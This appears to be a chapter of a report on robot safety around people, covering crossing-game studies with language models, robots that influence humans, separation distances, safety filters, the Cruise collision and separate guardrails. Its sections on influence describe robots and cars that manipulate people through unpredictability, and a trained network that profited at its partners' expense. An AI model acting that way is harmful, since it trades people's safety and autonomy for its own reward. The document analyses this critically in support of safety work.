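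*Learning When to Adapt* (2026) goes further with a method that estimates whether nearby people are reacting to the robot and adjusts the robot's behaviour to match. This is difficult to estimate because a pedestrian who swerves may be avoiding another pedestrian. In simulated crowds that ignored the robot, the method succeeded in 95.5% of tests, compared with 97.2% for a cautious version of a rival planner and 59.5% for a "naive" version. Although the method can take advantage of cooperation, it came within two percentage points of the cautious planner when there was none.

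The estimate is much less reliable. In the crowds that ignored the robot, the share of false positives, where the software wrongly judges that someone is reacting to the robot, fell from 27.4% to 12.6%, which is still about one in eight. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, the method was 73% accurate, averaged over those who avoided the robot and those who did not. Guessing would score 50%. A false positive is the dangerous error for the patient with the frame, so a hospital robot should assume she cannot give way unless it has strong evidence that she can.

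### What makes an encounter go well

The crossing game that Yang and colleagues ran at Tsinghua University in Beijing offers a way to measure whether two parties are cooperating. The 96 players were in groups of three. In each round, two of them played each other and the third played a simple program. Players did not know which opponent they had. This produced 3,456 games between people.

Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed, up to a maximum of 50. The first to cross gained 50. In a collision, the vehicle scored −100 and the pedestrian −150. From an even start, both would reach the crossing after ten seconds if neither changed speed, so at least one had to do so to avoid a collision. If one player held steady and the other accelerated for one second, they would score about 133 points between them. A collision would give them a combined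 score of −250, enough to cancel the points from almost two such games. Payment depended on each player's final ranking, which may have made people more competitive than they would be in the street.

Yang and colleagues then tested five lightweight language models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. They chose lightweight models to match the time pressure of the task, but even these were too slow to play live. Instead, each model took over one side of a recorded game for two seconds, at 6,924 chosen moments, while the other side replayed the person's recorded actions. A neural network trained on the human games estimated the chances of a collision and of crossing first.

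When given only a description of the game, four of the models increased the risk of a collision compared with the human players. GPT-5.4-Mini reduced it but gave up chances to cross first. Telling the models to predict the opponent's next move before choosing their own made almost no difference. Telling them to fear collisions made them safer but too cautious.

By comparing good and bad games, Yang and colleagues identified three principles of successful coordination.

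**Outcome predictability** means that both players can soon tell how the game will end. The measure is entropy, calculated from the estimated probabilities that the pedestrian crosses first, that the vehicle does and that they collide:

h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy h is 1.58 bits if all three outcomes are equally likely, and 0.54 bits if their probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%. In the best games, the sum of h over the whole game was usually below 5.27, equivalent to about 3.3 seconds of complete uncertainty. Predictability alone cannot be the goal, because h is also zero when a collision is certain.

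**Value alignment** means that one player claims priority and the other yields. Each player has an angle between 0° (selfish) and 90° (altruistic):

θ = arctan(r_other / r_self)

r_self = e^(αs/t) × e^(αv − v_mean)

r_other = e^(αs′/t)

Here s and s′ are the distances the player and the opponent have covered, t is the time elapsed, v is the player's current speed and v_mean is the average speed in the human games. The factor α is 2 for the pedestrian and 1 for the vehicle, which puts their speeds on a common scale. If both have made equal progress and are moving at average speed, both angles are 45°. If one then goes 1 m/s faster on that scale and the other 1 m/s slower, the angles become 20° and 70°. The sum is 90° in both cases, which is typical of the best games. If both speed up by 1 m/s, the sum falls to 40°, and if both slow down by 1 m/s, it rises to 140°.

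**Advantage awareness** means that the player in the better position goes first. It has no single formula. Yang and colleagues varied the starting positions and speeds and counted how often the vehicle crossed first. The player with the head start tended to cross first, but from an even start the vehicle did so more often because the pedestrian had more to lose.

Adding these principles to the prompt improved the results of all five models. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama then had a lower collision risk than the human players and were just as likely to cross first.

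### Playing against people in real time

For live games, Yang and colleagues trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under four different prompts. Each network played 432 games against 24 new participants. The scores below follow from the ratios they published, with the average for a player in the human games set to 100:

| Prompt that the network copied | Its own score | Its human partner's score |
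|---|---|---|
| Description of the game only | 50 | about 25 |
| Predict the opponent first | 114 | 76 |
| Avoid collisions above all | 112 | 144 |
| The three principles | 124 | 162 |

The network with the three principles did best for both players. Their combined score was nearly four times as high as with the network given only a description, and 43% higher than when two people played each other.

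The network that began by predicting its opponent scored well, but the people paired with it did worse than they would have against another person. The network resembles the corridor robot that has foresight but no norms. Developers of such a robot could report good performance if they measured only the robot's own results.

Pure caution meant giving up chances to cross first in the replayed games, but it did better in live play than that suggests. Its combined score was only about 11% below that of the three principles and about 28% above that of human pairs. A hospital might accept the lower score in exchange for simpler behaviour. Yang and colleagues report scores for the live games but not how many ended in a collision, so we cannot tell which network was safest.

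In computer-only tournaments, networks trained to copy the human games never did as well as the three principles. The network trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, probably because its training games included no recoveries from a bad start. An assessor should therefore be wary of a developer who removes all the awkward encounters from a robot's training data.

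Training a network by trial and error on its own score also failed. The network scored well at its opponents' expense, and its estimated collision probability settled at about 15%, compared with 5% for a network also rewarded for following the principles.

### What six seconds at a keyboard leaves out

The games lasted 6.2 seconds on average. Players moved along fixed straight lines, could change only their speed and knew exactly where the other player was. They could not make eye contact or wave someone through. All were adults, and the oldest was 55. Yang and colleagues expect the approach to extend to delivery robots, but the formulas could cause problems in the corridor.

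The value-alignment measure infers intentions from speed. A patient who stops to catch her breath gets an angle close to 90°, as if she were generously giving way. If the robot is also waiting, the sum of their angles approaches 180°. The prompt treats this as both sides being too polite and tells the model to accelerate if it can avoid a collision. The robot would then set off beside a resting patient, which the hazard analysis identified as unsafe.

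Advantage awareness is also a poor guide for a robot among patients. In the game, the vehicle may go first because a collision would harm it less. The same reasoning would give a 100 kg robot priority over a woman with a walking frame. Advantage awareness may describe how people behave, but the norm on a ward is that the robot gives way to the patient, and a developer who uses these measures must put that norm first.

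Advantage awareness is still useful when robots meet each other. When two copies of the same network played each other, they did much better with this principle, because it led one of them to go first. Two identical delivery robots in a narrow corridor would also need a way to settle which one goes first.

### When people get to know the robot

Yang and colleagues hid the opponents' identities so that players could not adapt to a particular one. Hospital staff, however, may meet the same robot several times a day and will learn its habits.

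*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of how this learning changes people's responses. Participants shared a simulated road with a driverless car programmed to slow them down, for instance by moving into their lane. The car's software assumed that a driver would always respond to the same move in the same way. Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 each on a motorway, at a junction and at a roundabout.

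The tactic worked at first, but its effect wore off. The 45 online participants, who chose between yielding and passing, passed the car more often by the end. The ten who drove with a steering wheel and pedals got further along the road in their last encounters than in their first. They had practised without the car until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so better driving skill is unlikely to explain much of the change.

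Sagheb and colleagues propose that the robot keep track of three things:

- the physical situation, such as where both cars are and how fast they are moving;
- the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively;
- the rule by which the person changes strategy, such as "if this car keeps cutting in, stop letting it".

The robot can measure the first but has to infer the other two from what the person does. This kind of problem is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "decision process" means that the robot chooses actions to maximize its reward over time. Each action changes the traffic now and may also change how the person responds next week.

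Suppose the car's software is 80% sure that a driver still follows a "give way" rule and yields nine times out of ten. It puts 20% on the driver having switched to a "block" rule and yielding only twice in ten. The driver then refuses to yield twice in a row. The two weights become

- give way: 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008
- block: 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128

so the chance that the driver has switched is 0.128 / 0.136, or 94%. Software with a fixed model would treat both refusals as bad luck and cut in again.

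Exact solutions are usually impractical, so Sagheb and colleagues tested two approximations. In the first study, 11 people carried blocks across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. The drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding late, which made it hard to predict. Over 25 crossings, it spent less time backing away from people than a drone that used a fixed model of them.

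In the second study, 20 people drove beside a simulated car that used three control methods, with 30 drives on a motorway and 30 at a junction for each method. By the end, only the car that modelled how drivers adapt still slowed people down or crossed ahead of them. It also had fewer collisions than the other two at the junction, but on the motorway it had about as many as the car with random variations added to its movements. Participants found the car that modelled adaptation harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more.

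These results conflict with the first Tsinghua principle. The best crossing games soon became predictable to both players, whereas the drone kept its influence by staying unpredictable. The results differ because Yang and colleagues looked for what helped both players, while Sagheb and colleagues rewarded the robot for achieving its own goal.

A model of how people adapt can help the robot put their safety ahead of speed. If patients learn that the delivery robot always waits, they will probably stop hurrying out of its way, which is good even if deliveries take longer. The software could use the same three-part model to detect when familiarity makes patients less cautious, with a reward for keeping a safe distance rather than getting past quickly.

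### When influence becomes manipulation

A robot cannot avoid influencing the people around it. Sagheb and colleagues define influence as behaviour that changes what a person does and increases the robot's reward. The definition does not require the person to benefit, and they sometimes use "manipulate" to mean the same thing. They warn that badly designed influence can do harm, for example by making drivers more aggressive towards cars that keep cutting in, but their framework does not distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence.

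One useful test is whether the tactic would still work if the robot announced it. Moving left early so that the patient can see where to walk passes this test. Lurching forward to make her step back fails, because it only works if she doesn't know that the robot always planned to stop. The drone's random switching also fails, since it worked by keeping people unsure when the drone would yield.

Openness is not enough, because the person must also be able to refuse without danger or much inconvenience. If a robot announced that it would not slow down for anyone, people would get out of its way, but the robot would be openly threatening them. A fit visitor can ignore a robot that edges forward, but the patient with the frame may feel that she has no choice, so the same movement can be a fair request to the visitor and still coerce the patient.

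The case for assertiveness is stronger for a driverless car. If pedestrians learn it will always stop, some may step out whenever they like, and the car will hardly move. Human drivers deal with this partly by being a little unpredictable. A car company could argue that its cars need the same freedom, but a fleet repeats its tactics with millions of people, who cannot negotiate with it individually. The cars could instead be assertive in ways people can learn, such as taking turns at a busy crossing and making it obvious when they are about to go.

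An assessor can begin with the reward function, which defines what the developer trained the robot to achieve. In the driving studies, it rewarded the car for slowing the participant down. That was reasonable for an experiment on influence, but in a product it would need a justification that other drivers could accept. The assessor should also check how people's waiting times and detours have changed over months. If these have increased while the robot has become faster, the robot may be saving time at people's expense.

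### How far ahead to look

A longer time horizon lets the robot detect problems earlier but makes its predictions less accurate. In the corridor, the rule is that the robot must begin to stop while the patient is at least 3.5 m away. Under this rule, it needs two seconds to brake and must leave her three more, so its software has to predict at least five seconds ahead. But its prediction of which side she will be on is almost worthless after two seconds.

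The way out is to ask less of the more distant predictions:

| Time ahead | Two standard deviations of sideways position | What the robot can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.3 m each way | Whether it has enough clearance beside her |
| 2 seconds | 1.2 m each way | Whether to slow down, but not which side she will be on |
| 5 seconds | 3.0 m each way, wider than the corridor | Whether they will meet, and where it could wait |

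When planning five seconds ahead, the robot needs only a place to wait that leaves the handrail free, rather than a clear path past her. It can drive there slowly while its predictions improve, so it doesn't freeze and doesn't have to assume that she will step aside.

Most planners also repeat their calculations several times a second and carry out only the first part of each plan, so new measurements correct errors before they grow. Trautman describes planners that also keep the predicted uncertainty constant, on the grounds that the robot will soon replan. This stops the uncertainty from growing to cover the whole corridor, but it makes distant predictions look more reliable than they are. An assessor should check that the robot can still stop if the next measurement shows that a prediction was dangerously wrong.

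Liu and colleagues allow for errors in distant predictions by reducing the penalty for entering someone's predicted position. The penalty halves with each step, from 10 points one step ahead to 0.625 at the fifth. Giving distant conflicts less weight makes sense only because they are less certain, since a collision does the same harm however early the software predicts it. If the software already estimates how likely each conflict is, halving the penalty as well counts the uncertainty twice and may leave the robot too little time to respond.

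Computing time sets another limit. The robot that Chen and colleagues simulated could choose among 80 combinations of speed and direction at each step. Looking three steps ahead would mean comparing 80³, or 512,000, sequences, so their software explores only the most promising actions. It could therefore discard an action, such as stopping early, that looks poor at first but would turn out to be the safest.

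A developer can test a proposed horizon by replaying recorded encounters with a longer horizon. If looking eight seconds ahead instead of five never changes the robot's immediate action, five is probably enough for those encounters, but if it would have made the robot slow down sooner, five is too short. The recordings should include people who walk slowly, stop without warning or fail to notice the robot, since they are most likely to need the extra time.

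Planners cannot simulate three months of hospital life second by second. To detect slow changes in people's behaviour, developers can record how much room people leave the robot and how often they give way to it, and compare the figures from week to week. If patients leave 80 cm in the first week and 50 cm in the tenth, the software should stop using predictions based on the first week, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

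## Keeping a safe response available

A hospital can learn from weekly measurements that the robot's predictions about patients are out of date, but the robot has to be safe until someone corrects them. It therefore needs protection that works even when it wrongly predicts what a person is about to do. The simplest protection is for the robot to stay far enough away that it can stop in time, whatever the person does.

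### A distance that needs no prediction of intent

Factory engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the gap between a robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before the gap falls below a minimum. The formula for that minimum comes from a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It now belongs to part 2 of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), in an annex that Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe as binding. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set it out as

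S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here S_p is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. The reaction time T_r runs from the moment the system should respond until braking starts, and the stopping time T_s runs from then until the robot is still. The table works through a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and takes another 0.3 s to stop:

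| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far a person walks while the robot reacts and stops, at 1.6 m/s | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves while reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while stopping | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or other body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
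| S_p | Total | 1.19 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person walking for 0.4 s. The robot arm in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) took 0.1 s to react and another 0.43 s to stop, which raises S_h, the distance the person covers in that time, to 0.85 m alone.

The formula assumes that the person walks straight at the robot, so their intentions don't matter. It still models the person by assuming a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m in the same 0.4 seconds, so the robot would need a gap of 1.75 m.

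The times must also be worst cases. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that functional safety standards require validated figures that cover the longest software running times and the effects of hardware faults. This is a problem for a robot that depends on a large model. If the software usually responds in 0.1 s but occasionally takes 0.6 s, the extra half second adds 0.8 m for the person's movement and 0.5 m for the robot's, which more than doubles the required distance.

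Hartmann and colleagues note that part 1 of ISO 10218 excludes healthcare robots and service robots that deal with the public, but the reasoning still applies to the hospital robot. It needs two seconds and one metre to stop from 1 m/s, so with the other values unchanged its separation distance is 4.76 m. The gap between the robot and the patient's frame is only 1.2 m even if they keep to opposite walls, so the robot could never pass anyone at full speed. If it had to stop whenever a person came within 4.76 m, it would hardly move at visiting time. A designer who relies on this distance to avoid prediction therefore faces the freezing robot problem again.

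### What the distance costs

The same caution reduces how much work gets done in factories. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Respondents named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

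Part of the loss comes from people who have no business with the robot. A laser scanner typically watches a fixed area around it, and anyone who steps inside stops the machine, including a colleague on the way to lunch. A smaller area catches fewer passers-by, but the robot must then move more slowly or brake harder. These invented figures assume that each stop costs 20 seconds:

| Protective distance | Permitted speed | Stops per hour | Time lost per hour |
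|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m | 100% | 20 | 400 s |
| 1.4 m | 92% | 3 | 60 + 288 = 348 s |
| 1.1 m | 80% | 1 | 20 + 720 = 740 s |

The middle distance is best here, but the best choice depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when they install the robot. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record people's movements around two working factory cells over several shifts. They then used software to replay those movements against each permitted distance and find the distance that lost the least time. In one cell, the recommended distance was 1.435 m, down from 1.744 m. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average, although confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing the data behind that figure.

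The method is safe because every distance it considers still satisfies the formula, and the camera cannot change the robot's settings. If the camera misses someone, the recommendation may be less productive but not less safe. The two companies made this a condition of taking part.

Recalculating the distance continuously can save more time. Bajrami and colleagues cite laboratory work in which this cut task times by up to 61% compared with a fixed application of ISO/TS 15066. The robot's sensors must then track the person at every moment, which is easier in a laboratory than on a factory floor. Himmelsbach and colleagues also suggest using thermal cameras to distinguish people from driverless trolleys, so that the trolleys can come closer. But clothing hides much of a person's heat, and if the software mistakes a warmly dressed worker for a trolley, it will reduce the distance for a person.

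### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each action the planner proposes and changes or blocks it if necessary. It keeps the robot inside a set of states from which it can still avoid harm, where a state includes speed as well as position. The corridor robot needs one metre to stop from 1 m/s, so at that speed it is inside the set when it is 1.5 m from a wall. At 0.8 m it is outside the set, because no command can prevent a collision even though the robot has not hit anything yet.

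Reachability analysis calculates this set. One version starts from collision states and works backwards to find every state from which the robot could not avoid a collision if the person moved in the worst possible way. The remaining states are safe. The planner can operate freely within them, and the filter takes over at the boundary. The calculation grows very quickly with the number of state variables, so computing the set exactly is usually infeasible for a robot arm beside a moving person.

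Another version works forwards, calculating everywhere the robot and the person could reach in the next moments and checking whether the two regions overlap. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods of this kind that let an arm keep working with a person only about 0.2 m away, provided sensors measure the person's position continuously. Much of the gain comes from checking the movement the arm is about to make rather than its fastest one. In the worked case above, a robot moving at a quarter of the speed with the same braking would need 0.61 m instead of 1.19 m.

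A control barrier function slows the robot gradually as it approaches the edge. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

(rate of change of h) ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that is zero at the edge and grows with h. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, measure h as the distance in metres to the edge and set α(h) to 0.25h. Their robot may therefore approach an unsafe area at 1 m/s from 4 m away, at 0.5 m/s from 2 m and at 0.1 m/s from 40 cm. It gets slower and slower and never crosses the line.

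The filter picks the permitted command closest to the planner's original command. If the robot is heading diagonally towards a wet patch, the filter reduces its speed towards the patch but does not change its sideways speed.

### When the filter has the wrong model of the person

The guarantee fails if people do something that the model excludes. Suppose the corridor robot's filter uses this rule but treats the patient as a stationary obstacle, while she is in fact walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s. At a gap of 2 m, the filter lets the robot approach at 0.5 m/s. It lowers the limit as the gap shrinks, but her own movement keeps closing it. The gap after t seconds is

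h(t) = 4e^(−t/4) − 2

which reaches zero after 2.8 seconds. Every command obeyed the rule, and the robot and the patient still met.

If the filter had allowed for her walking speed, it would have made the robot stand still at 2 m and back away if she came closer. Backing away can also be dangerous, as the lawsuit over the Starship robot in Arizona alleges. The filter could instead assume she might move in any direction at 1.6 m/s. In two seconds she could be anywhere within 3.2 m, which covers the whole width of the corridor, so the robot would freeze.

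The model of the robot matters too. Ravichandran and colleagues' filter assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, and they say that fast driving would need a more detailed model. If a hazard appeared 50 cm ahead of the corridor robot, their rule would lower its target speed from 1 m/s to 0.125 m/s, but with its gentle brakes the robot would travel almost a metre before slowing that much. An assessor should ask what speeds and braking are assumed for both the robot and the people around it, and for evidence of what the robot does when someone exceeds them.

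### Filters that take meaning into account

A filter based on distance lets a robot carry a cup of water the same way it carries a dry sponge. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a filter that limits how a robot arm may rotate when it holds the cup, but not when it holds the sponge. In their tests, the typical rotation speed was 75% lower with the cup. They also changed α so that the arm slowed down earlier around the same objects when carrying water. According to Tsai and colleagues, in a kitchen setting the filter stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

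Other filters need someone to list the rules for a place beforehand. Ravichandran and colleagues designed theirs, called CORE, to work out the rules from what the robot sees. It has three stages:

1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, lists safe and unsafe areas using four relations: on, near, around and between. For example, it may mark the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe.
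2. Other software finds those objects in the image and places them on a map of the floor divided into 20 cm squares. It treats a square as safe if at least half of the observations of it were safe.
3. A control barrier function keeps the robot inside the safe squares.

The threshold in the second stage is lenient, since a square that looked unsafe in four images out of ten still counts as safe. A hospital might want a stricter one, even though the robot would then stop more often for hazards that are not there.

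Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the planner steered the robot somewhere it should not go, such as behind a line of traffic cones. CORE prevented 93% of these violations. A version that wrote its rules before seeing the place prevented 17%, and an ordinary obstacle filter prevented none, since a robot can drive between cones without touching them.

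They then ran 30 trials on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. CORE succeeded in 26 of them, including 13 of the 15 with a safe planned route and 13 of the 15 with an unsafe one. In one failure, the vision-language model wrote an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe route. The other three happened because software misidentified an object or put the unsafe area in the wrong place. The barrier function enforced every area that CORE had drawn correctly.

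The two violations with CORE on the real robot therefore came from perception errors, which better control mathematics would not have prevented. With only 15 attempts, the true violation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated that at least 90% of journeys are guaranteed to stay safe if their estimate of how often the model detects hazards is right. For a robot making a hundred deliveries a day, that guarantee would allow up to ten violations a day.

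Speed also limits CORE. Its vision-language model took 4.1 seconds to judge an image, and in that time the corridor robot and an approaching patient would close a gap of more than six metres. Two of the simulated failures happened because the model missed a hazard at first and recognised it too late. CORE is therefore better suited to signs, cones and wet floors than to people. It also has no rules that depend on time, so it could not by itself keep a robot waiting for a police officer the robot can no longer see.

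### The Cruise collision

All these filters need a safe fallback, and most use stopping. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco stopped after a collision, then caused much of the harm by moving again.

A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped briefly. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

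The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the two companies, and its *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling out of the traffic. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software was no longer tracking her as a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

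Pulling over is a reasonable response to a scrape along the door because it clears the lane for other traffic, including ambulances. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or pressed against it. The software had no evidence that this was true. It had only lost track of her, as Waymo's car in Austin had lost track of the officer.

The weak "until" from temporal logic can express a safer rule:

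□(Collision → (Stopped W SurroundingsChecked))

After a collision, the car stays where it is until someone or something confirms that moving is safe. This might block a lane for several minutes until an operator clears it, but moving too soon could cause an injury that nobody can undo. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

### Loads that spill and robots that fall

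Stopping too sharply can also hurt someone. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) presents an emergency stop for robot arms that carry open containers. The software repeatedly calculates the fastest stop that will not spill the liquid. For one movement, Tsai and colleagues report that an ordinary stop took 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. The new method took 0.87 seconds and tilted the water by 5.3 degrees.

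The gentler stop took 0.14 seconds longer, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers another 22 cm in that time. A robot carrying hot soup therefore needs a larger separation distance than the same robot carrying towels.

A traditional emergency stop is a hazard for a two-legged robot because it usually cuts the power. A factory machine then comes to rest, but a walking humanoid falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, point out that a humanoid's safe state is to stand still and keep balancing, which requires working motors, sensors and software. A sudden halt can also knock the robot off balance. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stop.

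Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a safety system for a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 m by 1.5 m workspace. When someone crosses a light curtain on the open side, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless command to stop. The researchers cut the wireless connection in four ways, three times each, and every time the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

They put the longest response time to an intrusion at about 1.1 seconds. That total appears to include only the usual wireless delay. With the full 192 milliseconds that the system tolerates before treating the connection as lost, the response would take nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 2 m in that time, more than the length of the workspace's shorter side.

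Engineers have established methods for certifying the types of sensors and controller this system uses, but not for certifying the robot's balancing software. Ding and colleagues cite a conventional emergency stop whose power switches fail dangerously about once in 690 million hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for the humanoid, and twelve successful stops are too few to estimate one. No dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids covers the balancing software yet.

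Researchers are trying to make the balanced stop more dependable. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a G1 could still stop safely from its current posture, so that the robot can begin stopping before it is too late. They have run the network on a real robot. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports a learned stop that succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starting positions, which means it failed about once in 28 attempts. The positions came from recorded movements unlike those in its training, so they were probably harder than those in normal factory work. Still, for now, a barrier that keeps people out of falling distance is better protection than a learned stop.

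### Why the fallback must stay possible

A fallback is useful only if the robot can still carry it out when needed. The corridor robot's rule, to begin braking while the patient is at least 3.5 m away, works when the robot isn't carrying a tray. Suppose it is now carrying soup and can slow down at only 0.25 m/s² without spilling. It needs four seconds and 2 m to stop, and the patient walks another 2 m in that time. If the robot began braking at 3.5 m, they would meet after 3.2 seconds, while it was still moving. To leave her the same three seconds to spare, it would have to begin braking at 5.5 m.

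The surroundings can also remove a fallback. For example, a row of parked beds might block the door side of the corridor for 6 m, leaving only the lane beside the handrail. The robot needs six seconds to get through, and the patient covers 3 m in that time. If she is less than 3 m beyond the far end when the robot enters, they will meet inside, where the robot can only block her rail or reverse. The robot therefore has to decide whether to enter before it reaches the first bed, even though the lane ahead is empty.

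A predictive safety filter deals with this by ensuring that the robot always has a safe fallback. Before each short movement, the filter searches for a safe fallback that would start where the movement ends. If it finds one, the robot makes the movement. If not, the robot carries out the fallback found on the previous cycle. This works as long as the filter's assumptions about the load, the floor and the people nearby are correct.

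The reserve also has to allow for delay. Tsai and colleagues stress that this delay runs from a change in the scene to a change in the robot's movement. A model that issues commands ten times a second may still be slow to react if it plans movements in batches and the robot must finish each batch before starting the next.

Choosing a safe response is harder when the robot is holding a dangerous object, because stopping doesn't remove the danger. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. If a check on the robot's plans simply forbids hot objects near children, it rejects the plan, and the robot freezes, still holding the pan, while the child keeps approaching.

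In their alternative, the software turns the danger into a distance that the movement filter can enforce. Because the pan is hot, the robot must stay 1 m from the child, instead of the 0.3 m that would be enough to avoid a collision. The robot slows down and takes the pan to a place further away. If the filter cannot keep that distance, the plan check rejects the plan or refers it to a person. The example does not specify what the robot does with the pan while it waits for an answer. It would be safer for the robot to choose a place to put the pan down before lifting it, and to check on the way that the place is still free.

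### Should safeguards be separate from the model?

Kim and colleagues argue that robots running on foundation models need separate, modular guardrails, such as the plan check and movement filter in this example. Some developers train safe behaviour into the model through human feedback or written constitutions, but Kim and colleagues argue that this is not enough.

In their design, a monitoring layer assesses risks in what the robot perceives, plans and does. A decision gate can reject a plan, and an action gate can change or block a movement command. Every command must pass through the gates to reach the motors. Their assessment of the alternatives comes down to this:

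| Where the safety comes from | What it can cover | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Usual behaviour, including many hazards that nobody listed | Cases where the model is wrong, since nothing stands between it and the motors |
| A filter on movements | Collisions, excessive force and joint limits | Dangers that depend on meaning, such as how to hand over a knife |
| A check on plans | Unsuitable actions, such as putting a toy on a stove | Disturbances while the robot carries out an approved plan |
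| Models of people's intentions and preferences | Behaviour that people find predictable and comfortable | Enforcement when the robot has misread someone |

The best argument for separating the safety filter from the model is that training data contains few catastrophes, so the model gets little practice handling them. Engineers can also test or replace a small filter without retraining the model. Because CORE's parts are separate, Ravichandran and colleagues could also trace each failure to a particular stage.

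But separating the gate from the robot's model does not guarantee that their errors are independent. A gate that judges meaning has to interpret the scene, so it will probably use a foundation model too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that two such models may share training data and make the same mistakes. Suppose the robot's model proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks and the gate misses 1% of dangerous proposals. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If the gate instead misses half of the dangerous proposals this model makes, it happens once in 2,000 tasks, which is 50 times as often. A developer who claims the first figure should have to show that the errors are independent.

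Gates can also make a robot worse at its job. If each gate applies its own strictest limit, the robot may have no permitted action left, as with the frozen robot and its hot pan. A well-trained model could sometimes find a better response than a gate that can only block actions. Kim and colleagues want the gates to coordinate, but the more each gate relies on information from the others, the harder they are to test separately.

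The evidence is not yet conclusive. Kim and colleagues support their argument with illustrative examples rather than an experiment. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, found limited evidence for safety built into the model that chooses a robot's actions. That is a reason not to rely on training alone, but it doesn't prove that training cannot work. Not every robot needs the full set of gates. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can be safe mostly because it is too light and slow to injure anyone.

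The case for at least a separate movement filter is convincing when a robot is strong or heavy enough to injure someone, because the filter can enforce a distance or force limit without information about why the model selected a movement. A separate judge of meaning is harder to justify until developers can show that it catches errors the main model makes.

Even the first conclusion is harder to apply to humanoids. The Siemens safety system is separate from the robot and can command a stop at any time, but only the robot's own balancing software can carry it out. The developer must therefore assure that software as part of the safeguard, no matter how many gates surround it.

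## Testing complete interactions

The corridor robot's perception, planner, safety filter and brakes may each pass their own tests. The robot can still harm a patient, because small errors add up over an encounter and some dangers arise only from how correct steps combine.

### Why passing every step is not enough

Suppose a robot decides correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without an error is

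0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

The corridor robot makes ten decisions a second, so it makes 1,000 in under two minutes. For 99% of journeys of that length to be free of errors, it could make only about one error in 100,000 decisions.

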